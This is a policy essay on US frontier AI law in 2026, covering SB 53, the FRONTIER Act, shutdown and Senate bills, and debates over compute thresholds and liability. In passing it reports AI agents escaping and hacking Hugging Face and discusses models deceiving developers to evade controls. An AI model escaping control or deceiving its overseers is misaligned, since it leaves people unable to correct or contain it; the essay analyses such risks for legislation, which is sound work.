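SB 53 had been in force for eleven months by December 2026. Its most visible result is the frameworks companies have published, such as the one Anthropic wrote for the law and released in December 2025. These frameworks are weak evidence that the law changed what companies do, because 20 AI companies had already promised similar documents at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and several had published them. The law mainly adds a penalty for breaking a promise that used to be voluntary. A company can still weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days.

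In an early accusation under SB 53, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cyberattack capabilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. Only the attorney general can take such a claim to court. A law that enforces companies' own promises gives them a reason to make those promises vague, and the rules on what a framework must contain can only partly prevent that.

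The number of incidents that companies have reported is not public. SB 53 keeps the reports confidential and requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymised summaries each year from January 2027. The count may be low even if accidents are common, because the law defines incidents narrowly. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts without injury, but only if the model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, does so outside a test designed to provoke this, and does so in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

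In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was reported hurt, so under this wording the loss of control alone would not have required OpenAI to tell California. OpenAI would have had to report the escape only if its agents had deceived it in the way the law describes. If the reports are meant to give the state early warning of a catastrophe, the definition is too narrow, because it leaves out many of the near misses that would provide that warning.

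### The campaign against state laws

Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI before most of these laws existed. Their 2025 tax and spending bill at one stage contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones.

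An executive order cannot displace a state statute by itself. The task force has to persuade a judge that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law, and Congress has passed no statute on frontier models. States kept legislating after the order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act within days, and Illinois passed SB 315 six months later. The order may still have discouraged bills in other states, but that is hard to measure. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override state laws.

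The most detailed response came in June from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have made the main duties in the three state laws national. It would also have required outside audits and made large developers hire private "independent verification organisations", licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the developers were adequately controlling catastrophic risks.

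In return, states would have lost for three years the power to regulate the development of AI models. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft would also have overridden a Californian law that requires developers to summarise their training data, and part of another that requires large services to mark AI-generated images, audio and video. States could still have regulated how people use AI. The draft also preserved product liability and other general laws, so it would not have blocked a lawsuit like Megan Garcia's against Character Technologies.

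The draft set a ceiling on state regulation, but a higher one than CAN-SPAM had set for junk email, since it included audits, which neither California nor New York requires. State attorneys general could also have helped to enforce it. The stronger objection to the draft was that states could not have responded to new risks until the ban on their laws expired. On 16 June more than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove the pre-emption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

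### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan dropped most of the draft's other subjects, such as workforce training, and introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill on 23 July 2026, days after the Hugging Face attack. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). One sponsor, Erin Houchin of Indiana, said that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

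The bill uses the same 10^26 threshold as the states but sorts developers into three tiers, mainly by how much they spend on AI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| Developer | Test, with spending counted over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
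| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a framework; yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Also hire a licensed verification organisation |

The change from revenue to spending affects which companies have to publish a framework. A start-up that has trained a frontier model, earns $60 million a year and has spent $1.5 billion on development would not count as large under SB 53 but would under the FRONTIER Act. An established firm with a frontier model, $600 million in revenue and $300 million in AI spending would count as large only under SB 53. Spending is the better guide to who is building the most capable models, because a laboratory may train one long before it has many customers. But the FRONTIER Act also keeps a revenue test, so a laboratory with nothing on sale would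 not have to publish a framework however much it spent.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, whereas the bill would allow up to $1 million per violation per day. A company that published its framework 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. The bill would also make loss of control a reportable incident, and the summary does not limit this to cases where someone is hurt. If the full text is equally broad, a developer would have to report an escape like the one in July to the Commerce Department.

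The verification organisations would have the hardest job. They would decide whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. There is no agreed way to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of mass death, so two honest assessors could reach opposite answers about the same model. The developer would also choose and hire its assessor. The bill addresses this conflict of interest with federal licensing and a yearly report to Congress on whether the organisations remain independent of the industry.

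The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it, and the developer could demand a fast hearing and then go to court. No federal official could restrict a frontier model on this ground in any other way. These limits include much of what the June export directive against Anthropic lacked.

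The July bill also narrowed the pre-emption. On catastrophic risk, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about transparency, audits and verification, or incident reporting. They would keep their authority over child protection, privacy and the use of AI. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft, now backs the bill. The word "new" could mean that existing state laws stay in force, but Trahan's summary describes the clause as aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

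In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the pre-emption. It also complained that whistleblowers would have no channel for reporting violations, although the June draft had at least banned retaliation against them.

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version, ahead of the full text, Targeted News Service reported. The update would make the federal rules a floor, so states could add stricter ones, for example by covering smaller developers or demanding faster reports. This answers the states' main objection but gives up the single national standard that Obernolte promised in July, so Republicans may see less reason to vote for it. Companies would not necessarily have to do the same work twice, because all three state laws let a developer comply by meeting a federal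 standard that the state accepts as equivalent. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's own.

### A shutdown bill and a Senate draft

Other members of Congress wanted stricter rules. In July, a House bill revived the duty to be able to shut down a model, which had disappeared from state bills after the veto of SB 1047. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill following OpenAI*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, reports that the bill would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Ignoring an emergency shutdown order could cost a company $20 million a day. Lieu, a California Democrat, cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason for mandatory safeguards.

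Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Minnesota Democrat) began to negotiate their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters account of the terms in mid-September, before the senators had published any text. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

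Unlike the framework laws, a duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions, not only to keep its promises. SB 1047 included a similar duty, and industry opposition helped defeat the bill. The negotiators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on children's safety.

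None of the federal proposals had become law by early December. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the bill still in Energy and Commerce in September. On 16 September, Rep. Lori Trahan and nine other members from both parties urged House leaders to take up AI legislation immediately, in a letter quoted in her office's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). The next day, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

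The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the House elected in November. Axios had expected that if the Democrats won the House, they would probably build on their own party's framework instead of Trahan's deal with Obernolte. On 1 December Trahan argued that voters had backed limits on AI and that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to provide them.

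## Which of the old arguments hold for frontier AI

While Congress debated these bills, lawyers repeated most of the arguments others had made about genes and the internet. Each argument depends on some fact about the technology, and what was true of websites or DNA tests may be false of frontier models.

### Whether AI is one subject

Easterbrook doubted that cyberspace was a single legal subject, and several lawyers now have the same doubt about AI. Huddleston (2025), in *Is AI a Horse or a Zebra*, applies Easterbrook's view to disputes over AI and free speech. She would reserve special laws for questions that are truly new and for cases where existing law stops people from using AI to express themselves. The law professor Gregory Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), argues more broadly that general law defines a wrong by what someone did, so it already covers harm that people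 cause with new tools.

One of his test cases is libel by a chatbot. ChatGPT falsely stated that an Australian mayor named Brian Hood had gone to prison for bribery. Libel law has never required a human author, only that someone at fault publish a false and damaging statement. In 1983 a Georgia court considered a libel claim over a telephone directory that misprinted a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". By the same reasoning, an AI company is liable if careless design produced the statement, or if the company learns that the statement is false and keeps publishing it.

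Accidents without an obvious culprit are harder cases. A self-driving car may swerve to avoid an obstacle that does not exist, and nobody may be able to trace the error to a choice by the driver or the manufacturer. Dickinson thinks the common law has enough options. Courts can make the manufacturer pay without proof of fault. They can presume carelessness if such accidents rarely happen without it, as an English court did in 1863 after a barrel fell from a flour dealer's window onto a passer-by. They can also leave the loss with whoever suffered it, in which case he recommends private insurance.

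*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) favours regulating AI but also doubts that it is one subject. Software that predicts who will repay a loan or do well in a job helps someone make a decision about a person, so one set of rules on bias and explanation can cover most of it. A model that generates text can write children's stories, legal documents or computer code, which raise unrelated problems. A law covering all these uses has to rely on technical features such as training compute, which reveal little about any particular harm. Wang and colleagues would instead regulate uses and their effects.

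Rules on use can cover more than their drafters expect, however. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect people's access to jobs. A firm that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed both, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. They also point out that users can do little about some dangers. If a model learns during training to deceive people, the customers who later use it will probably not notice.

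The argument therefore holds against a single statute for everything called AI, but only in part against frontier laws. Those laws deal with a few kinds of disaster, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes human control. The most capable models are the most likely source of these disasters, and the developer is often best placed to prevent them. General law can adapt to a chatbot's libel because the victim can find the statement and knows which company to sue. The victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack often can't find what the model produced or tell which company to sue.

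### Three models and a threshold

GINA's definition of a genetic test leaves out newer tests that measure other changes to DNA. Compute thresholds in AI laws may go out of date in a similar way.

Heron took 0.9 × 10^26 operations to train, and Ibis took 1.1 × 10^26. Wren took only 0.02 × 10^26, but its developer distilled it from Ibis's answers. On hacking tests, Heron does as well as Ibis, and Wren does almost as well. Heron and Ibis come from large companies that each spend $3 billion a year on AI research, while Wren comes from a small rival that spends $20 million.

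| | Heron | Ibis | Wren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | 0.9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 0.02 × 10^26 |
| US state threshold (10^26) | Below | Above | Below, unless Ibis's operations count |
| EU threshold for systemic risk (10^25) | Above | Above | Below, but the Commission could designate it |
| Proposed test: developer spends over $1 billion a year | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

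If the state laws are meant to monitor models that could help hackers, their threshold is under-inclusive, because it misses both Heron and Wren. Missing Heron is not a serious objection by itself, since any numerical limit separates cases that are nearly alike, as a speed limit does. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the law routinely relies on rough proxies, but they point out that no research has shown models above 10^26 operations to be especially dangerous. Supporters of California's SB 1047 mostly defended the number as a way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do.

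The thresholds depend on the scaling laws, which OpenAI researchers set out in 2020. They found that language models improve predictably as developers increase data, model size and compute. *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (Boine, 2026) describes how European lawmakers, who had little time to react to ChatGPT, took their threshold from AI safety researchers who expected this pattern to continue.

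In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers. It does better on many tasks when it has more computing power for this reasoning, and a threshold based on training compute does not count that power. OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, which almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, it beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. A few months later, the small model o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both. A developer can also run dozens of small models together on one task.

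Caputo (2025) went further in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, suggesting that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, might soon stop producing big gains. Companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large training runs, and some researchers thought that good text was running out. Others disagreed. The criticism of compute thresholds holds either way, because a threshold becomes less accurate once other methods add much to a model's abilities.

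A model's total also depends on what the law counts. If one of Heron's training runs crashed and its engineers had to repeat 0.15 × 10^26 operations, counting the repeated operations would bring Heron to 1.05 × 10^26, over the state threshold. The same would happen if the developer used that much compute to generate artificial training data and the law counted it. Wren stays far below the threshold if only its own training counts, but goes over if the law adds all the compute used to make Ibis.

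Ball and Ramakrishnan raise further questions about models that keep learning after release and models whose design another AI system discovered. Legislators can answer all of these questions, but states may answer them differently, and developers have a reason to stay just under the limit.

A threshold can also become over-inclusive, because as computing gets cheaper, models behind the frontier will cross 10^26 operations. Dickinson describes a similar change in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 against hackers who broke into government and financial systems. In 1996 Congress extended it to practically any computer connected to the internet. Computers then spread through offices, and employers began to use the Act against staff who broke workplace computer policies. It took until 2021 for the Supreme Court to rule that misusing information one is allowed to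 see does not violate the Act.

SB 1047's cost limit of $100 million was meant to prevent this. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) point out that the limit would have been out of date within months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of its time, after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model R1 was built on. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition regularly. They admit that this gives unelected officials a lot of power over an important industry. Regular updates would keep the limit current but would not help much if compute had become the wrong thing to measure.

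### Regulating the company instead

The objection that definitions go stale holds against compute thresholds, but legislators can define the target of a special law in other ways. Ball and Ramakrishnan would choose which companies to regulate by their research spending. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the models, and legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods.

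They compare AI developers to banks rather than drug makers. Nothing a drug maker does after selling a pill makes that pill more dangerous, but bad management can quickly make a safe bank account risky, so regulators supervise the whole bank. An AI developer can also create danger without changing a model. It might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee who is sabotaging its safety systems.

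A company-based law also doesn't have to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust and combine existing models, so a duty to report on each new one could lead to arguments about whether an adjusted model counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require regular reports on any important new abilities in a company's models, with extra reports on major decisions made between the regular ones.

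A company might try to avoid such a law by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be easy to spot among so few companies, and banking law already treats firms under common control as one. Their approach would cover Heron and Ibis but not Wren. They acknowledge that dangerous abilities may spread to developers far behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer to this. Strict rules on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' help. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest investing heavily in defending critical infrastructure.

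The FRONTIER Act would combine the two kinds of test. It would not cover Heron's developer, even though the company spends $3 billion a year, because training Heron took fewer than 10^26 operations.

### Like harms and unlike treatment

Genetic laws protected Carol, whose raised risk of breast cancer came from her genes, but not Denise, whose equal risk came from radiation. AI statutes create similar gaps. Boine notes that companion chatbots such as Character.AI use fairly small models, far below the European threshold for systemic risk. They also fall outside the European list of high-risk uses, which concentrates on areas such as hiring and education. Yet the death of Sewell Setzer, the Florida teenager whose mother sued Character.AI's maker, suggests that these chatbots can do serious harm.

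This is a good reason to fix European law, but it counts less against frontier laws in general. GINA decided who would receive a benefit, so leaving Denise out cost her money. SB 53 places duties on developers and leaves people's existing rights to sue intact. If Wren helps a thief empty a bank account, the victim has the same claims as before California passed the law. Regulators may also have good reason to watch some sources of harm more closely than others. They supervise large banks more strictly than small ones because the failure of a large bank can bring down others, even though a customer who loses her savings suffers equally either way.

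The argument therefore holds in part. It would be much stronger against a special law that replaced ordinary liability, such as a safe harbour for developers that follow an approved safety plan. Under such a law, people harmed by Ibis might have fewer rights than people who suffered the same harm from Wren.

### Whether rules favour the largest companies

Dickinson warns that early rules protect large companies, because small rivals struggle to pay the costs of complying and large companies help to write the rules. For example, when Mississippi required social networks to check users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating there. California legislators hurried to pass the state's 2018 privacy law to head off a stricter ballot initiative, and industry lobbyists softened the text.

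The present frontier laws put little burden on small rivals, because the main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $2 million audit, for example, would be a minor expense for such a company. The argument that special laws hurt small rivals therefore fails for now, though it could become true if computing gets cheaper and legislators lower the revenue limit.

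Industry influence is a more realistic concern. The state laws that passed mostly require what leading companies had already promised to do, and Winter and Bullock report that some of those companies have asked for mandatory audits. The companies may take the risks seriously, or they may prefer rules they can easily meet. So far, lobbying has usually produced weak duties, not duties that only large companies can afford. Dickinson recommends that legislatures do nothing, but that would not make those duties stronger.

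### The charge of hype

Critics of genetic laws feared the laws would encourage people to see genes as destiny. Similarly, one objection to frontier laws is that a statute about catastrophic AI lends official support to companies' boasts about their products. Boine mentions scholars who accuse companies such as OpenAI of pretending to build human-level AI to raise their value. She answers that OpenAI's founders set out to build it and most early employees believed in the goal. That answers the charge of dishonesty, but people who believe in the goal can still exaggerate what their products do.

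Herbosch makes a more careful version of the point in *Beyond the False Dichotomy* (2026). He thinks legal writers often attribute the abilities of imagined future systems to current ones and then conclude that existing law cannot handle them. Describing a machine as unpredictable can also distract from the people who built it and should answer for it.

This objection no longer holds for hacking, at least. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, and Winter and Bullock note that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. The evidence is thinner for a permanent loss of human control, which has not happened. But lawmakers can require companies to test for that danger without assuming that the tests will find it, and tests that found little would deflate the hype. The objection mostly fails,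 although it is still a good reason to avoid writing predictions about AI into a statute.

### Rules that developers already write

Lessig argued that software regulates its users, often without them knowing who made the rules. This applies even more to AI models. Developers decide which questions a model refuses, how it speaks to a lonely teenager and whether it helps find weaknesses in software. A user whose request is refused usually cannot tell whether the refusal comes from the law, company policy or an error.

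Dickinson overlooks this when he argues against regulating technology companies. He writes that the alternative to the status quo is "whatever Google might wish the law to be". But Google already sets many of the rules for its own models, without having to persuade a legislature. If large companies are powerful enough to shape statutes, they keep that power when they are left unregulated.

Some developers publish model specs, documents that describe how their models should behave. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest requiring covered companies to keep an up-to-date spec for every model they offer to the public. Each company would still choose the content. Once a spec is public, general law can cover more of the company's conduct, since the FTC can treat a broken promise as a deceptive practice, as it did with privacy policies.

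Lessig's argument holds as a case for making developers publish their rules, but it is a weaker case for letting legislators write them. Lessig worried that governments would hide their policies in software, as a government would if it quietly told developers which political topics to avoid.

### Harm that nobody could pay for

Dickinson wants the law to allow innovation by default and respond once someone has been hurt. This approach works if a court can order enough compensation to make companies careful, but some AI accidents could be too large for that.

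Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a security flaw that carries a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of letting someone cause $200 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million a year. The company can't lose more than its $10 billion, so its expected loss is $10 million a year. If a repair costs $50 million, society gains from it, but the company saves money by taking the risk. A company with more assets has a stronger incentive to make the repair, though no court can compensate people who have died.

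Dickinson proposes private insurance to cover injuries that AI systems cause when nobody is provably at fault. This makes sense for car accidents, which happen at a fairly steady rate, so insurers can cover them from many customers' premiums. A single AI disaster would bring all the claims at once. A victim's own insurance also doesn't make the developer more careful.

Winter and Bullock illustrate the point about severity with nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear bombs and pay for the damage afterwards, though people can reasonably complain that governments have regulated nuclear power too heavily. But Winter and Bullock doubt that the risk of catastrophe justifies strict limits on AI research now, because authoritarian countries would probably continue the research and powerful AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a war.

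Both points are persuasive. The argument about compensation holds because lawsuits after a catastrophe cannot be the only protection against one. But it does not show which precautions a law should require.

### What only developers know

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, explains why AI models are harder for governments to inspect than earlier products. A regulator can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and test it against well-understood science. Nobody can yet read a model's billions of internal steps and predict what it will do. Companies also keep their best models' training methods secret, and academic laboratories cannot afford to reproduce them. As a result, perhaps only the companies' employees know the answers to some questions about the risks.

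Dickinson also starts from lawmakers' ignorance, but he reaches the opposite conclusion. He relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central authority can collect the knowledge needed to plan an economy, because it is scattered among millions of people. On this view, legislators who write detailed rules for AI are turning guesses into legal obligations.

Hayek's point about dispersed knowledge applies well to the uses of AI, since no legislature can know how every hospital, school and small business will use a chatbot. It applies poorly to the results of developers' safety tests, because a few companies hold them and a law can require those companies to hand them over. Developers may not know everything about their models, which sometimes have abilities their makers have not noticed, but they know more than anyone else. This argument for special law holds because so few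 companies are involved.

### What legislators can pass

Rothstein accepted imperfect genetic laws that met his conditions when nothing better could pass. Winter and Bullock make a similar argument to people who want much stricter AI laws. They think a treaty against frontier AI development has no realistic chance in the near future, whereas disclosure laws have already passed, so they argue that supporters of a treaty should back disclosure too.

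Rothstein's main worry was that a weak law would delay a better one. The short record of frontier AI laws is fairly encouraging on this point. Illinois added audits nine months after California enacted a law without them, and members of Congress introduced two new bills in the month of the attack on Hugging Face. No such event brought legislators back to Denise's problem. But a federal law could stop this progress by barring states from adding duties, as CAN-SPAM did with junk email.

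He also wanted legislators to be candid about a law's gaps. SB 53's requirement that companies report a loss of control generally covers only escapes that kill or injure someone, though people who hear about it might assume it covers every escape. The pragmatic argument holds in part, and it depends on legislators leaving room to improve a law and admitting that it needs improvement.

### Differences from genes and websites

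Frontier AI differs from the internet and genetic information in how severe the possible harm is, and in three other ways that affect several of the arguments.

Slow courts did limited damage in some internet disputes, such as those over software licences, because the technology at issue changed little while they deliberated. AI developers may replace a model several times before a lawsuit over it ends. Such rapid change makes detailed statutes go out of date faster, as Dickinson says, but it also weakens his case for waiting for judges. Winter and Bullock add that a government needs years to recruit experts and set up secure ways to test models, so it has to start before a danger is obvious.

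Frontier AI also differs in how few companies develop it. Thousands of laboratories, clinics and insurers handled genetic information, and anyone could start a website, but Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier, which makes supervision cheap. Lessig's browser rule depended on similarly few companies, and phone apps would later have bypassed it. Caputo warns that the frontier could also become more crowded if companies find ways to improve models without huge training runs.

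National security also matters more for frontier AI than it did for the internet or genetics. Governments could leave most questions about cookies or DNA tests to the courts for decades, but they are unlikely to do so with a technology that helps people attack power stations. Congress had passed no law for this purpose when the Commerce Department used export rules to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026. Legislators therefore have less choice between special and general law than Easterbrook did. If they do not create an emergency power with published reasons and a right of appeal, officials will probably improvise one from statutes that provide neither.

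### Laws that gather information

Winter and Bullock contrast the American government's hands-off treatment of the early internet with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which personal computers soon made obsolete. They leave out Section 230, a special internet statute that has lasted thirty years. The 1992 Act failed because it named particular machines, while Section 230 survived partly because it describes a relationship between a service and the content other people post on it.

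Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should avoid detailed rules on AI for now and collect information so that they can regulate competently later. A transparency law makes a company publish information, and a reporting law makes it give information privately to an agency. In 2024 the Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that, by their account, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it.

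Hadfield proposes a national register for frontier models, like those for cars and pesticides. Developers would state how much compute and data they used, where the data came from, what tests they ran and what they know about the model's abilities and risks. They would not have to meet any standard. The information would stay confidential, and the government would use it to decide whether more rules are needed.

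Most of the old objections are weaker against laws of this kind. A definition that covers too many models creates some paperwork for their developers but does not stop them from releasing anything. A disclosure duty leaves general law in place and can help a court decide whether a developer was careless. Herbosch, who is sceptical of treating AI as exceptional, also favours adding narrow duties to existing law to document AI systems and make clear who is accountable for them. The objection that definitions go out of date still has some force, because a register with a threshold of 10^26 operations would not include Heron or Wren.

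Rules about information can still change behaviour. The genetic consent laws that Miller and Tucker studied only required people to be told about privacy risks and to agree, yet testing fell sharply. Similarly, a developer that must report dangerous abilities has a reason not to look for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan see this problem in any law that applies only once a model shows a dangerous ability, which is one reason they prefer a spending threshold. A developer can't avoid a spending threshold by not looking for dangerous abilities, but once covered it could still choose easy tests. Legislators can specify some of the tests or require outside auditors, though either step brings them closer to setting fixed rules.

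Hadfield's register shows how easily the two kinds of law can merge. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new worker has permission to work, and stop using the model if the government suspended its registration. Hadfield presents this as a useful off-switch for emergencies. But a law that only requires information could then be used to take a product off the market, so it would need the same limits as any other power to do that.

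An auditor who checks whether a developer followed its own published plan mostly gathers facts. Winter and Bullock also want auditors to judge whether the plan is good enough, and under the FRONTIER Act, licensed organisations would decide whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks. Those decisions set a standard of safety even if no legislator writes it down, so Dickinson's warnings about guesswork and industry influence fully apply to them.
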